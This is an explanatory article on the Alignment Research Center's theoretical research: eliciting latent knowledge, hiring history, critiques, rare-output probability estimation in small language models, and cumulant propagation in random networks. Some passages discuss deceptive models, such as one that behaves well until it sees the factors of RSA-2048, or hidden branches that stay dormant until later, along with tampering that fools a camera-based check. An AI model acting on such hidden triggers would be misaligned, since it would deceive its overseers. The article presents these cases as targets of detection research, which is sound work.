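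The builder then suggests that AI assistants teach people the physics first. The breaker replies that gradient descent may produce knowledge with less computing than any kind of science would need to explain it, so training the assistants might take far more computing than training the model they are supposed to check. ARC treats that as a failure too, since it wants a method that needs only a little more computing than ordinary training. ARC could reject this proposal on paper in a few paragraphs, while trying it would have required AI systems that could do science and honestly explain it, which nobody had in 2021.

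### What working on paper costs

ARC acknowledges on its website that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. But it lets ARC consider many ideas quickly and rule out most of them without writing any code.

The first round with the diamond shows how ARC might miss something. Perhaps training reliably produces the honest reporter, because translating what the predictor knows is simpler for a network than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to push training in that direction, but the builder could not win the round by pointing to a tendency seen in today's networks. They were strict because they feared that a method could fail without warning. A method that relies on people seeing through an AI system's tricks might work well until the system surpasses people at some key skill, and then fail before anyone could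 develop a replacement.

Christiano wanted theory and experiments to go on in parallel, and did not think everybody should start on paper. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a training method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. Even if theorists found a really good algorithm, he expected the applied work to outweigh the theoretical work by orders of magnitude in the end. ARC chose to do only the theoretical part, which helps explain why a few theorists seemed enough, but it also meant that ARC was relying on others to do the applied work.

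Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress toward a solution or have a clear idea of why the problem was hard. According to ARC's October 2024 overview, it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the report. The one it found most promising depends on heuristic explanations, which are mathematical and don't need to be read by a person. Normally the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a diamond will be there, but after tampering it forecasts the same picture for a different reason. With a good explanation of the normal case, a program could flag the abnormal one without anyone understanding how the tampering worked. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The builder-breaker game therefore helped lead ARC to its present program by eliminating alternatives, but it can't show whether such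 explanations can be found for real networks.

ARC did not publish its first full experimental paper, the study of small language models, until October 2024, when it was about three and a half years old. It explained in the overview that its experiments were mostly meant to help it come up with theoretical ideas and probe them, not to test assumptions about how AI systems behave. This is consistent with ARC's rule that a proposal can't depend on empirical assumptions, which leaves little reason to test them.

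### From two researchers to five

ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, when it posted *ARC is hiring!* in early 2022. It wanted to add one or two more that year and hoped to grow significantly over the next few years. Applicants did not need a research background. ARC mainly wanted people who would enjoy proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the report on the SmartVault.

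By June 2023 the theory group had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton, and up to three temporary ones at any time. ARC explained in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023) that its work had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it now had more need of people trained in mathematics, physics or computer science. Applicants did not need experience in AI alignment. In January 2024 ARC paused hiring without giving a reason and said it expected to reopen in the second half of the year.

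Christiano left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, where he says he was technical lead. Hilton was later ARC's executive director until Christiano returned. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback. ARC's team page lists five researchers, of whom only Christiano and Hilton were permanent members in 2023. ARC also has one person in operations.

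These numbers don't include visitors, who do a good deal of the work. In 2023 ARC offered visits of one to three months and expected to invite about half of the visitors to join full-time. Visits now usually last ten weeks and are available all year, according to ARC's hiring page. Most of the team started as visitors, which lets both sides find out whether they suit each other. ARC is also open to hiring directly for permanent jobs, but the requirements are much higher. A strong theoretical background is still typical, and experience with machine-learning experiments is welcome but not necessary. One of ARC's research posts credits six researchers, visitors and collaborators by name, one more than the number of full-time research staff. Hilton has also taken part in MATS, a program that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors.

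ARC never presented smallness as a goal in these notices, and in 2022 it wanted to grow. The reasons it gave concerned the kind of people it needed, so any account of why there were so few of them has to rely on inference.

The group probably stayed small partly because of its method. A group that rejects most ideas by argument has little use for engineers or large computers, and another person helps only if they are good at that kind of argument. Supervision may also have limited its size. In 2023 team members mostly worked alone and checked in with a research advisor, for example twice a week. Three permanent members with their own research could not have advised many newcomers this way.

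The work was also hard to pass to outsiders. In 2023 ARC offered prizes for solving some problems about filling in missing entries of matrices, but it warned applicants that these problems were more difficult, self-contained and precisely stated than usual. Much of its research lay between a mathematical problem and an informal question, and to make progress on that kind of problem, a person has to know what ARC wants the answer for.

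Lack of money seems a less likely explanation. ARC advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 in both hiring rounds and paid interns $15,000 a month, though this shows only what it was willing to pay each person. By early 2026, the wider field had attracted considerable funding and interest. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the first round of its Alignment Project had drawn more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The project had £27 million in total and supports work in many fields, including mathematics and learning theory, so it is unclear how many of the applicants could have done ARC's kind of theory.

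The hiring pause is harder to interpret. It came a month after ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit and three months before Christiano left. Either event could be related to the pause, but the dates are the only evidence of a connection.

### A critic asks for a more modest program

The October 2024 overview drew a long comment from Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC that spring on a work trial. Vaintrob thought ARC's questions about independence were good ones but doubted that the answers could support everything ARC had built on them. The overview's diagram puts heuristic explanations at the bottom, with the detection of rare failures, honest reporting and finally alignment itself resting on them. Vaintrob compared this with Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, which are simple rules for updating a grid of cells.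 It would take results, not just a diagram, to justify treating cellular automata as the foundation of physics.

Vaintrob wanted more experiments on which independence assumptions hold in practice. For example, a network that recognizes or generates pictures of cats has to deal with the random-looking texture of fur. ARC had no guess about which parts of the network can be treated as independent while still getting that texture right, and Vaintrob thought it should have at least some ideas at this level. In the comment, Vaintrob asked for a less ambitious and more collaborative version of ARC's program, in which researchers would work with others in interpretability to improve and check the assumptions used in analyzing real models. Any new safety methods would be a welcome by-product.

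Hilton replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC had started on heuristic explanations, and that the reply did not fully answer it. Hilton was comfortable defending the broad idea that explanations of networks should be mathematical, and found it promising to judge those explanations by some measure of information. But Hilton thought ARC's most specific ideas were probably too specific and that ARC had focused on them too much.

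Hilton conceded less about experiments. ARC was already running some on toy systems, to learn from putting its ideas into practice rather than to test empirical assumptions. Hilton wanted to balance persuading skeptics against acting on ARC's own convictions, and pointed out that ordinary interpretability research had very rarely beaten simpler methods at useful tasks. Vaintrob replied that by this standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until somebody used evolution to breed better crops.

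Vaintrob's second comment went further and questioned the focus on the worst case. Theorists who prepare for the worst case tend to distrust any regularity in today's networks, because training could remove it. Vaintrob thought the risk depends on the kind of regularity. A theory that needs some number to be exactly zero fails after the slightest change, but other properties survive every small change and can break only in ways that people would notice. Much of modern physics relies on such robust properties, and physicists found them by starting from real systems. They saw that very different materials can behave alike, then worked out which large class of systems allows the same simplifications. In Vaintrob's view, they would have made little progress by trying to analyze every conceivable magnet.

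If Vaintrob is right, the breaker has been rejecting some proposals too easily. A method could safely depend on a property of real networks if the property was robust enough, and finding such properties takes experiments. ARC could reply that nobody knows how robust a property is until someone trains a powerful model in a way that puts pressure on it. But that seems a reason to test such properties on small models rather than assume from the start that they will all fail.

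The following April, Vaintrob took back part of the criticism. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob (2025) recalls that ARC's favorite examples, such as the twin primes, had seemed to be places where logic and statistics happened to meet, with no common theory behind them. That view changed after a conversation with Scott Aaronson. Vaintrob had been missing Gowers's principle that every outrageous coincidence has a reason. If a circuit outputs zero on every input, the reason may be logical, for example because it outputs 1 only when it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and there are none. The reason may also be statistical, for example because a hundred random-looking bits would all have to line up before the circuit did anything else. A theory that explained all such circuits would have to cover both kinds of reason. Vaintrob now thought that ARC had identified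 an interesting class of questions, but still stood by some of the other criticisms.

Several people at ARC had told Vaintrob about this principle during the work trial, but it had not made sense. It's a little worrying that a mathematician could spend three months in a group this small and leave without understanding one of its central ideas. If that was typical, hiring faster in 2024 might not have helped much.

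The physicist who visited for two weeks in late 2025 had a different experience. ARC provided some small research projects suited to a background in statistical physics, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* calls the group's problems "astonishingly concrete". Between the two visits, ARC had adopted sampling as its benchmark. Winer credits the benchmark with producing many concrete technical problems, and Neyman described 2025 as the fastest year of progress since starting at ARC as an intern in 2022. The number of people ARC could use seems to have depended partly on how precisely it could state its problems, though two visitors are not much evidence, and the first was trying to understand the whole agenda while the second had come for projects.

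## The first experiment, on rare outputs of small language models

Even before ARC made sampling its benchmark, it had one problem precise enough for a visitor to work on. This problem, low probability estimation, is to estimate the chance of an output too rare to turn up in any practical number of runs. In September 2024, ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggested that either experiments or theory could lead to progress on it. ARC's first full experimental paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), followed a month later. Gabriel Wu, whose Harvard thesis later introduced deduction–projection estimators, did the work with Hilton while visiting ARC. They made the problem small enough that they could find the right answers by brute force.

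### A rare word in place of a catastrophe

Researchers call the words and pieces of words that a language model scores tokens. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest score as the output, so the same input always gave the same output. They then picked an ordinary token t at random, such as "tree", and treated it as the catastrophe. The quantity to estimate was

Pr_{x∼D}[M(x) = t],

the chance that the model M outputs t on an input x from the distribution D.

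The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. They were trained on web text and code and had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions of random strings, with each token independent of the others. ARC's post about the paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), describes one distribution that produced hexadecimal characters, another that produced scraps of Python code ending in a colon, and a third that produced English words in random order. A fourth produced strings that began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued with random capital letters and punctuation.

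For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method under test could use only about as much computing as 2^16 (roughly 65,000) runs.

Ordinary sampling is almost useless with 65,000 runs. If a token has a chance of one in a billion, it will appear in only about one of every 15,000 tests of this size, and the tester will estimate zero in the rest. When the token does appear, the estimate will be one in 65,000, which is about 15,000 times too high. Even at the easy end of the range, where the chance is one in 100,000, the tester sees nothing about half the time, so a tester who gets zero can't tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion.

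### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" exactly when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. A tester could change the distribution so that half of all inputs contain the word, and half of the runs would then produce "tree". Inputs with that word would be 500,000 times as common as before, so the tester would count each one as 1/500,000 of a hit. The estimate is 1/2 × 1/500,000, or one in a million, and it takes a few dozen runs instead of many millions. In general, if an input has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, each hit counts as p(x)/q(x).

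The hard part is choosing q. Hilton explained that the best choice would make all the inputs that produce the token more common by the same factor. If q concentrates on only a few of them, the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally, one of the other inputs will be sampled with an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing q. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) considers each position in the input separately. It uses gradients, the same slope calculations that drive training, to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the score of t. It then changes the probability of token x_i at position i according to

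q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T),

where p_i is the original probability, s_i is the token's average estimated effect on the score of t, and T sets how strongly the method favors helpful tokens. This works badly if tokens matter only in combination, for example if t gets a high score only when the last two tokens of the input are the same.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with combinations by scoring the whole input:

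q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the score the model gives to t. There is no direct way to draw inputs from this distribution, so the method takes a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses gradients to propose a different token there, and accepts or rejects the change. The rule for accepting changes makes the walk visit inputs with the right frequencies in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

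### Extrapolating from the model's activations

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records some of its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. It then fits a probability distribution to these activations and calculates how often the model would produce t if the distribution were exactly right. This gives an estimate even when none of the inputs produces t.

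The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the score of t falls below the highest score on each input and fits a bell curve to these gaps. If the average gap is 10 points and the standard deviation is 2, t has the highest score only when the gap is five standard deviations below average, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million under a bell curve. But this estimate depends entirely on the far end of the curve, where there are no observations. Hilton said that the bell curves the team used to model the scores fitted the bulk of the data but not the tails.

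The team did find one useful feature in the bell-curve model, which was that it splits the activations into two independent parts. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) keeps the split and drops the bell curves. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the final scores.
2. Choose a direction in which a small change in the activations would make t win, after rescaling them to remove correlations.
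3. Split each record into a, the part along this direction, and b, everything else.
4. Combine every a with every b, and count the fraction of the n² combinations in which t would win.

Hilton compared this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle, then adding a red circle and a blue triangle to the collection. Using 65,000 records gives about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the runs Wu and Hilton used to find the true probabilities. A sorting trick avoids having to check them one by one.

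This is the presumption of independence again, and it can fail as it does in the coin-flip example. The rescaling ensures only that a and b are uncorrelated, which is weaker than being independent. For instance, if z comes from a bell curve centered at zero, z and z² are uncorrelated even though z determines z². When a and b depend on each other, the model would never produce some of the artificial combinations.

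QLD was the closest of these methods to ARC's theory, though still not very close. It uses only the end of the network, whereas Hilton hoped for methods that made much more use of the intermediate layers. It also takes its distribution from sample runs and assumes that other inputs will resemble the sampled ones, which Winer's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids.

### Importance sampling wins

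Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7, so the loss punishes false reassurance more than false alarm.

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other tokens, whose true probabilities they knew. If a method always returns zero, this adjustment gives every token the same fitted constant as its estimate. They represented ordinary sampling this way.

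Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD at every model size, and QLD did better than GLD, which barely improved on a constant estimate. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Performance also varied a fair amount across input distributions.

A more advanced method of the same kind, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both winners. ARC mentioned it but had not tried it, because the team was more interested in activation extrapolation.

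David Matolcsi, who had been a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little more than a year, discussed the result in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 series of posts. Matolcsi was working at the European AI Office by then but wrote in a personal capacity. Matolcsi liked the paper but called it a negative result for ARC's methods, though not a conclusive one, since these were first experiments. The method was inspired by ARC's idea of studying networks from the inside to catch what testing misses, and in this first trial on language models it performed worse than a search for bad inputs.

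### When no search can find the trigger

ARC replies that some triggers, such as those hidden behind a hash, are impossible to find. If a model output the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input, importance sampling would return zero for any chosen string, while treating the bits as coin flips would give the right answer, about one in 10^77. Wu and Hilton's targets were instead all ordinary tokens that had come up at least occasionally in a few billion runs, and a search has plenty of gradients to follow in small models. Their result shows that search does better on events like these, but it provides little evidence about the hidden branches that worry ARC most. Comparing the methods there would require a test with deliberately hidden triggers.

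The difference also matters for training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs on which a model misbehaves and train it to behave well on them. ARC pointed out that using gradient descent to lower an importance-sampling estimate is almost the same as adversarial training, because the estimate is calculated from bad inputs that the search has found. An activation-extrapolation estimate can be above zero even when nobody has found a bad input, so gradient descent can still lower it. Low probability estimation therefore generalizes adversarial training to cases where the search fails. The nearest existing technique is latent adversarial training, in which developers perturb a model's activations directly and train it to behave well anyway.

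ARC acknowledged that the experiment was far from realistic. Real inputs don't consist of independent tokens, and if the only danger were a single forbidden token, developers could block it. Harm is more likely to come from long outputs or from a model's actions in the world. But ARC noted that a formal definition can cover more than it might seem to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has a bug.

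### Matolcsi's wider objections

Matolcsi doubted that better methods would solve the problem. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each of these is true of two in 10,000 prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together in about eight in a trillion prompts. But rude people may also be more likely to lie. That correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so no analysis of the network can be relied on to find it.

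According to Matolcsi, ARC answered that an estimator needs to account for such correlations only as well as the model does. Matolcsi found this reasonable but thought it ruled out most everyday uses. A model usually doesn't represent how often strange prompts will make it misbehave, so a developer can't learn this from an estimator limited to the model's own information.

This matters less if developers use the estimate only as a quantity to reduce in training, as ARC hopes they will. Matolcsi thought this approach was promising and that experiments with much simpler tools than ARC had in mind could be fairly useful. But finding the right distributions to train on might be very hard. It is difficult to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and even harder to guess that a model will misbehave somewhere in it without being able to say where.

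A deceptive model might also choose a signal that hardly any distribution would include. Christiano's old example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge because it is so hard to factor. The model could easily check the factors. A tester who doesn't know them could only include random numbers, and the chance of hitting the right ones would be too small for training on it to have any effect. Matolcsi reported that ARC accepted this problem and expected to need a more sophisticated version of the method, or to rely on mechanistic anomaly detection instead.

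Hilton later suggested a partial solution for such cases. The tester might only need to define a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", without producing samples from it. An estimator that works from the weights might be able to use that description directly. This approach could also cover "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048", but only if the tester thought to check for RSA-2048.

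Matolcsi's biggest worry was that low probability estimation might not work at all. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and it replies with at least a hundred words. The reply could end with "I want to kill you" in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi could not see how anyone would add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the answer depends on what is there.

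ARC again replied that it needed to know the probability only as well as the model did. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what this meant for such a question. One clear meaning is that a scheming model has its own estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, and ARC wants to extract that estimate. But that would be the problem ARC started with in 2021, getting a model to report what it knows, and it's unclear how estimating probabilities over a whole distribution would help.

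ARC's newer standard, the matching sampling principle, doesn't depend on what a model "knows". But an estimate of zero meets that standard for very rare events, so the standard doesn't settle whether Matolcsi's question has a usable answer.

### A second look at the scores

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a new comparison on the same models and distributions. They objected to the step that replaces each estimate x with ax^c + b, because choosing the constants requires the true probabilities of other rare tokens, which nobody would normally have outside a test. They also found a bug in the public code for QLD that made it reject some valid solutions. Fixing the bug improved QLD's estimates.

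They designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could score the raw estimates. An adjustable setting controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They also added a method of their own, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). The table gives each method's average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

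| Method | Roughly equal penalties: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Low guesses cost more: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

QLD is now well ahead of both methods that beat it in 2024. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's correction had turned those zeros into sensible guesses, but the new loss penalizes the zeros.

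The exact margins mean little because the penalty for a zero is a choice, and a milder one sharply reduces the importance-sampling methods' losses. A tester could also legitimately fit a correction using tokens common enough to measure by sampling, as Parulekar and Liu did when they tuned their own method. That correction might help importance sampling on rare tokens. Still, the 2024 ranking depended heavily on information that a real tester would lack, which weakens the case for calling it a defeat for ARC's approach.

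QLD's estimates are mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Neyman and colleagues had warned about the opposite error, in which wrongly assuming independence makes a catastrophe seem far less likely than it is. Overestimating is the safer mistake in a safety test, and it explains why QLD does best when underestimates are penalized more heavily.

GA-AMLS breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and ranks them by how close t comes to being the model's output. It keeps the best 40 percent, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and changes the copies at random without letting them fall below that round's cutoff, then repeats the process. Since each round multiplies the probability by 0.4, an event with a chance of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

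The random moves depend on a model of which activations are typical, and GA-AMLS uses a fitted curve with heavier tails than a bell curve. In a small test with hexadecimal inputs, 92 percent of the estimates made with a bell curve were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 8 percent of those made with the heavier-tailed curve. GA-AMLS also treats the rescaled activations as independent of one another, so it still relies on QLD's main assumption and may reach activations that no real input would produce.

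With roughly equal penalties, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model, but GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long per token. Its advantage was mainly on the rarest tokens, where the true probabilities are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a typical error of 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least certain tokens, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently under the roughly equal penalties, although it kept its lead when they gave rarer tokens more weight.

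Neither method is accurate enough to rely on, even on these models, which have at most four layers. In repeated tests, the typical spread in the errors from token to token was a factor of 4 to 60 for QLD, depending on the model and inputs, and a factor of 5 to more than 1,000 for GA-AMLS.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Other researchers have moved on to longer outputs. They usually fix the prompt and let the model choose its words at random, so the randomness is in the output rather than the input. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), physicists at the University of Nottingham, did this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* with a model that writes children's stories. They gave it the start of a story about a rhinoceros and asked how often it would continue in language far too difficult for children, as measured by a standard readability formula based on the lengths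 of words and sentences.

Dorman and colleagues used transition path sampling, a method from the study of molecules. It cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep the change if the text becomes harder to read. They repeated this with different strengths of bias toward difficult text, then combined the results and corrected for the bias, as in importance sampling. They generated about 400 million tokens, roughly as many as in the 4.2 million stories they sampled directly for comparison. This let them estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach. The estimates for the rarest outputs might still change substantially with more computing, but were probably of the right order of magnitude.

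They also saw what the rare stories looked like. In one, the rhinoceros had a friend named Trurururu, with the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The model assigned this text quite a high probability, although its training data contained nothing like it. A probability estimate alone would not have revealed this repetition, which suggests the easy fix of limiting how often a token can repeat.

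Readability suits this kind of search because a story can gradually become harder to read. Dorman and colleagues note that for an event that is usually absent, someone has to construct a smooth measure of how close a text is to it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the ideal measure would be the chance, after each word, that the event will eventually happen. Before the first word, that chance is the probability one is trying to estimate.

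Researchers have therefore looked for approximate guides, some of them inside the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model will answer a particular question harmfully. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and reweight the answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They start many answers and keep shifting effort toward the unfinished ones whose internal representations suggest they are heading for the rare event. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on both small and modern large models.

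These methods use a model's internals to search better, but they still have to find inputs that produce the bad output. They could help developers measure the rare failures of today's models. They are much less useful against a branch that activates only in 2032 and has no detectable effect before then.

ARC itself did not continue with language models. It had used the experiment to test its ideas, and Hilton said in 2025 that the team had gone "back to basics" afterward. ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect that methods using a network's structure would eventually beat sampling, but Hilton agreed that it had not shown this for realistic transformers. A trained model has a lot of structure, which an estimator has to find before it can use. So the team turned to networks with random weights, which have no such structure to find, and later produced estimates of rare events in them that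 beat sampling.

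## Wide random networks, where theory and experiment agree

In May 2026 ARC published a method for estimating a random network's average output from its weights, without running the network. The paper is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues prove that the method beats sampling when the network is wide enough, and measure by how much. Wilson Wu, the first author, is not the Gabriel Wu of the language-model experiment. All six authors worked at ARC, with funding from the UK's Alignment Project.

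The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which alternates matrix multiplications with a fixed function φ:

M(x) = W_{L+1} φ(W_L … φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)) …).

The input x is a list of n numbers, each W is an n-by-n table of weights, and φ acts on every number separately. By default φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has L hidden layers of width n. Every weight is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps the numbers about the same size from layer to layer. Each number in the input is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate, from the weights of one such network, the average of each output over all inputs.

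The weights are random, but the estimator takes them as input. Much of the earlier theory of wide random networks describes averages over the weights, which would not help here. The last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over all networks is zero, even though the average for a particular network usually isn't.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each run takes on the order of n² multiplications when the number of layers is fixed, so the total is on the order of n²/ε² multiplications.

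### One neuron by hand

A neuron in the first hidden layer receives w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n. The x's are independent and follow standard bell curves, so this sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n². The squared weights average 2/n, so the variance is about 2. A ReLU given such an input with variance v has an average output of √(v/2π). For v = 2 this is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

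The variance differs between neurons, typically by about 0.18 at width 256. A neuron whose squared weights add up to 2.18 has an average output of 0.59 instead of 0.56. The estimator uses each neuron's actual sum of squares, so its averages for the first layer are exact. For a network with one hidden layer, the final result is also exact, because the last step only takes a weighted sum of these averages.

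A neuron in the second layer receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. The average of that sum is the weighted sum of the outputs' averages, so the calculation is still exact. Suppose this average is 0.8 for one neuron and −0.8 for another, which are typical sizes. Each first-layer output has a variance of about 0.68. If these outputs vary independently, the variance of each second-layer neuron's input is about 2 × 0.68, or 1.36. If the input also follows a bell curve, the two neurons' average outputs are 0.97 and 0.17. Repeating this for every layer gives an estimate for the whole network, using about as much computation as running the network twice.

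Neither assumption is quite true. First-layer neurons share the same inputs, so their outputs are slightly correlated, and a sum of 256 of them follows a bell curve only approximately. These small errors carry over into later layers. A more accurate estimator has to track how the activations depart from independent bell curves.

### Cumulants, layer by layer

Cumulants are statistics that do this. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its average. The second-order cumulant of X and Y is their covariance, κ(X,Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is exactly what the presumption of independence leaves out. The third-order cumulant κ(X,Y,Z) is what remains of E[XYZ] after the averages and covariances have contributed all they can:

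E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]κ(Y,Z) + E[Y]κ(X,Z) + E[Z]κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

When variables jointly follow a bell curve, all their cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far variables depart from a joint bell curve. Setting them to zero is another default guess, which assumes that the variables have no connections beyond those already counted.

Cumulant propagation carries these statistics through the network up to some maximum order K. Christiano and colleagues introduced it for arithmetic circuits in an appendix to their 2022 paper. At width 256, a layer has 256 averages, 65,536 covariances, about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting each ordering separately.

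Multiplying by a weight matrix is the easy step because the algorithm can compute its effect on the cumulants exactly. The algorithm multiplies the list of averages by the matrix once, the table of covariances twice (once for each neuron in the pair), and the third-order table three times.

The activation function is harder. The algorithm approximates φ by Hermite polynomials, the family ARC had used for half-spaces, fitted to each neuron's own mean and variance. If the inputs to two neurons follow a joint bell curve with covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is

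a₁b₁c + a₂b₂c²/2 + a₃b₃c³/6 + …,

where the a's describe the shape of φ around the first neuron's typical inputs and the b's do the same for the second. For two ReLU neurons in the first layer, a₁ and b₁ are both 1/2. A typical covariance between two such neurons is about 0.125 at width 256, so the leading term is 0.031 and the next adds only 0.0006. With K = 2, the algorithm keeps just the leading term. This costs less accuracy in wider networks, where the covariance between different neurons shrinks like 1/√n.

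The algorithm is therefore another deduction–projection estimator. Its projection step drops terms that matter too little to justify the computation they require. According to Hilton and colleagues, the algorithm combines the deduction and projection steps in practice.

### The terms that don't shrink

This approximation fails when the two neurons are the same neuron. The covariance of a neuron's input with itself is its variance, which stays at about 2 as the network gets wider, so the error doesn't shrink. For a first-layer ReLU neuron, the leading term is 2/4 = 0.5, but the true variance of the output is 0.68. The same problem affects higher-order cumulants whenever a neuron appears in them more than once.

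Wu and colleagues made two corrections. One is to treat powers of the activation function, such as φ², as functions in their own right. The variance of a neuron's output is E[φ²] − E[φ]², and for ReLU the algorithm can calculate both averages exactly under the bell-curve approximation. It then needs the series only for connections between different neurons. Wu and colleagues call the resulting statistics power cumulants.

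The other correction matters when K is odd. A third-order cumulant of three different neurons has a typical size of about 1/n. Most fourth-order cumulants are smaller, about 1/n^1.5, but those in which two neurons each appear twice are also about 1/n. An algorithm that stopped at the third order would therefore drop terms as large as some of those it kept. Tracking one extra number, the sum of these fourth-order cumulants over all pairs of neurons, is enough to fix this. The K = 1 version likewise needs one number beyond the averages, the average variance of a layer's outputs, which was the 0.68 in the hand calculation.

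The error analysis that produced both corrections also predicted that the mean squared error should fall like 1/n^K as the width n grows, but should not fall at all if the corrections are removed. Wu and colleagues tested this with an ablation, removing both corrections on ReLU networks with four hidden layers. The full algorithm's error closely followed 1/n^K at large widths. Without the corrections, the error stayed flat and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

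This is a better test of the theory than showing that the full algorithm works, because an algorithm can work for reasons other than the ones its designers give. ARC's choice of goal also seems to have mattered. The general idea of cumulant propagation was four years old, but according to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the team found the details that made it accurate only because it had set out to beat sampling.

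One more change made the algorithm faster without changing its answers. Multiplying a full third-order table by a weight matrix takes on the order of n⁴ operations. But the table can be written as a sum of simple products:

T(i,j,k) = Σ_m A(i,m) × B(j,m) × C(k,m),

averaged over the orderings of i, j and k. The algorithm can then multiply the smaller tables A, B and C by the weights and never write out T, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Each layer adds 6n new products to the sum, so the list gets longer as the calculation proceeds. The total cost of this factorized version grows with the square of the number of layers, and in a deep enough network it costs more than the original.

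### What ARC proved

The table compares the factorized algorithm with sampling for a fixed number of layers. It leaves out constant factors.

| Maximum order K | Mean squared error | Cost of cumulant propagation | Cost of sampling for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
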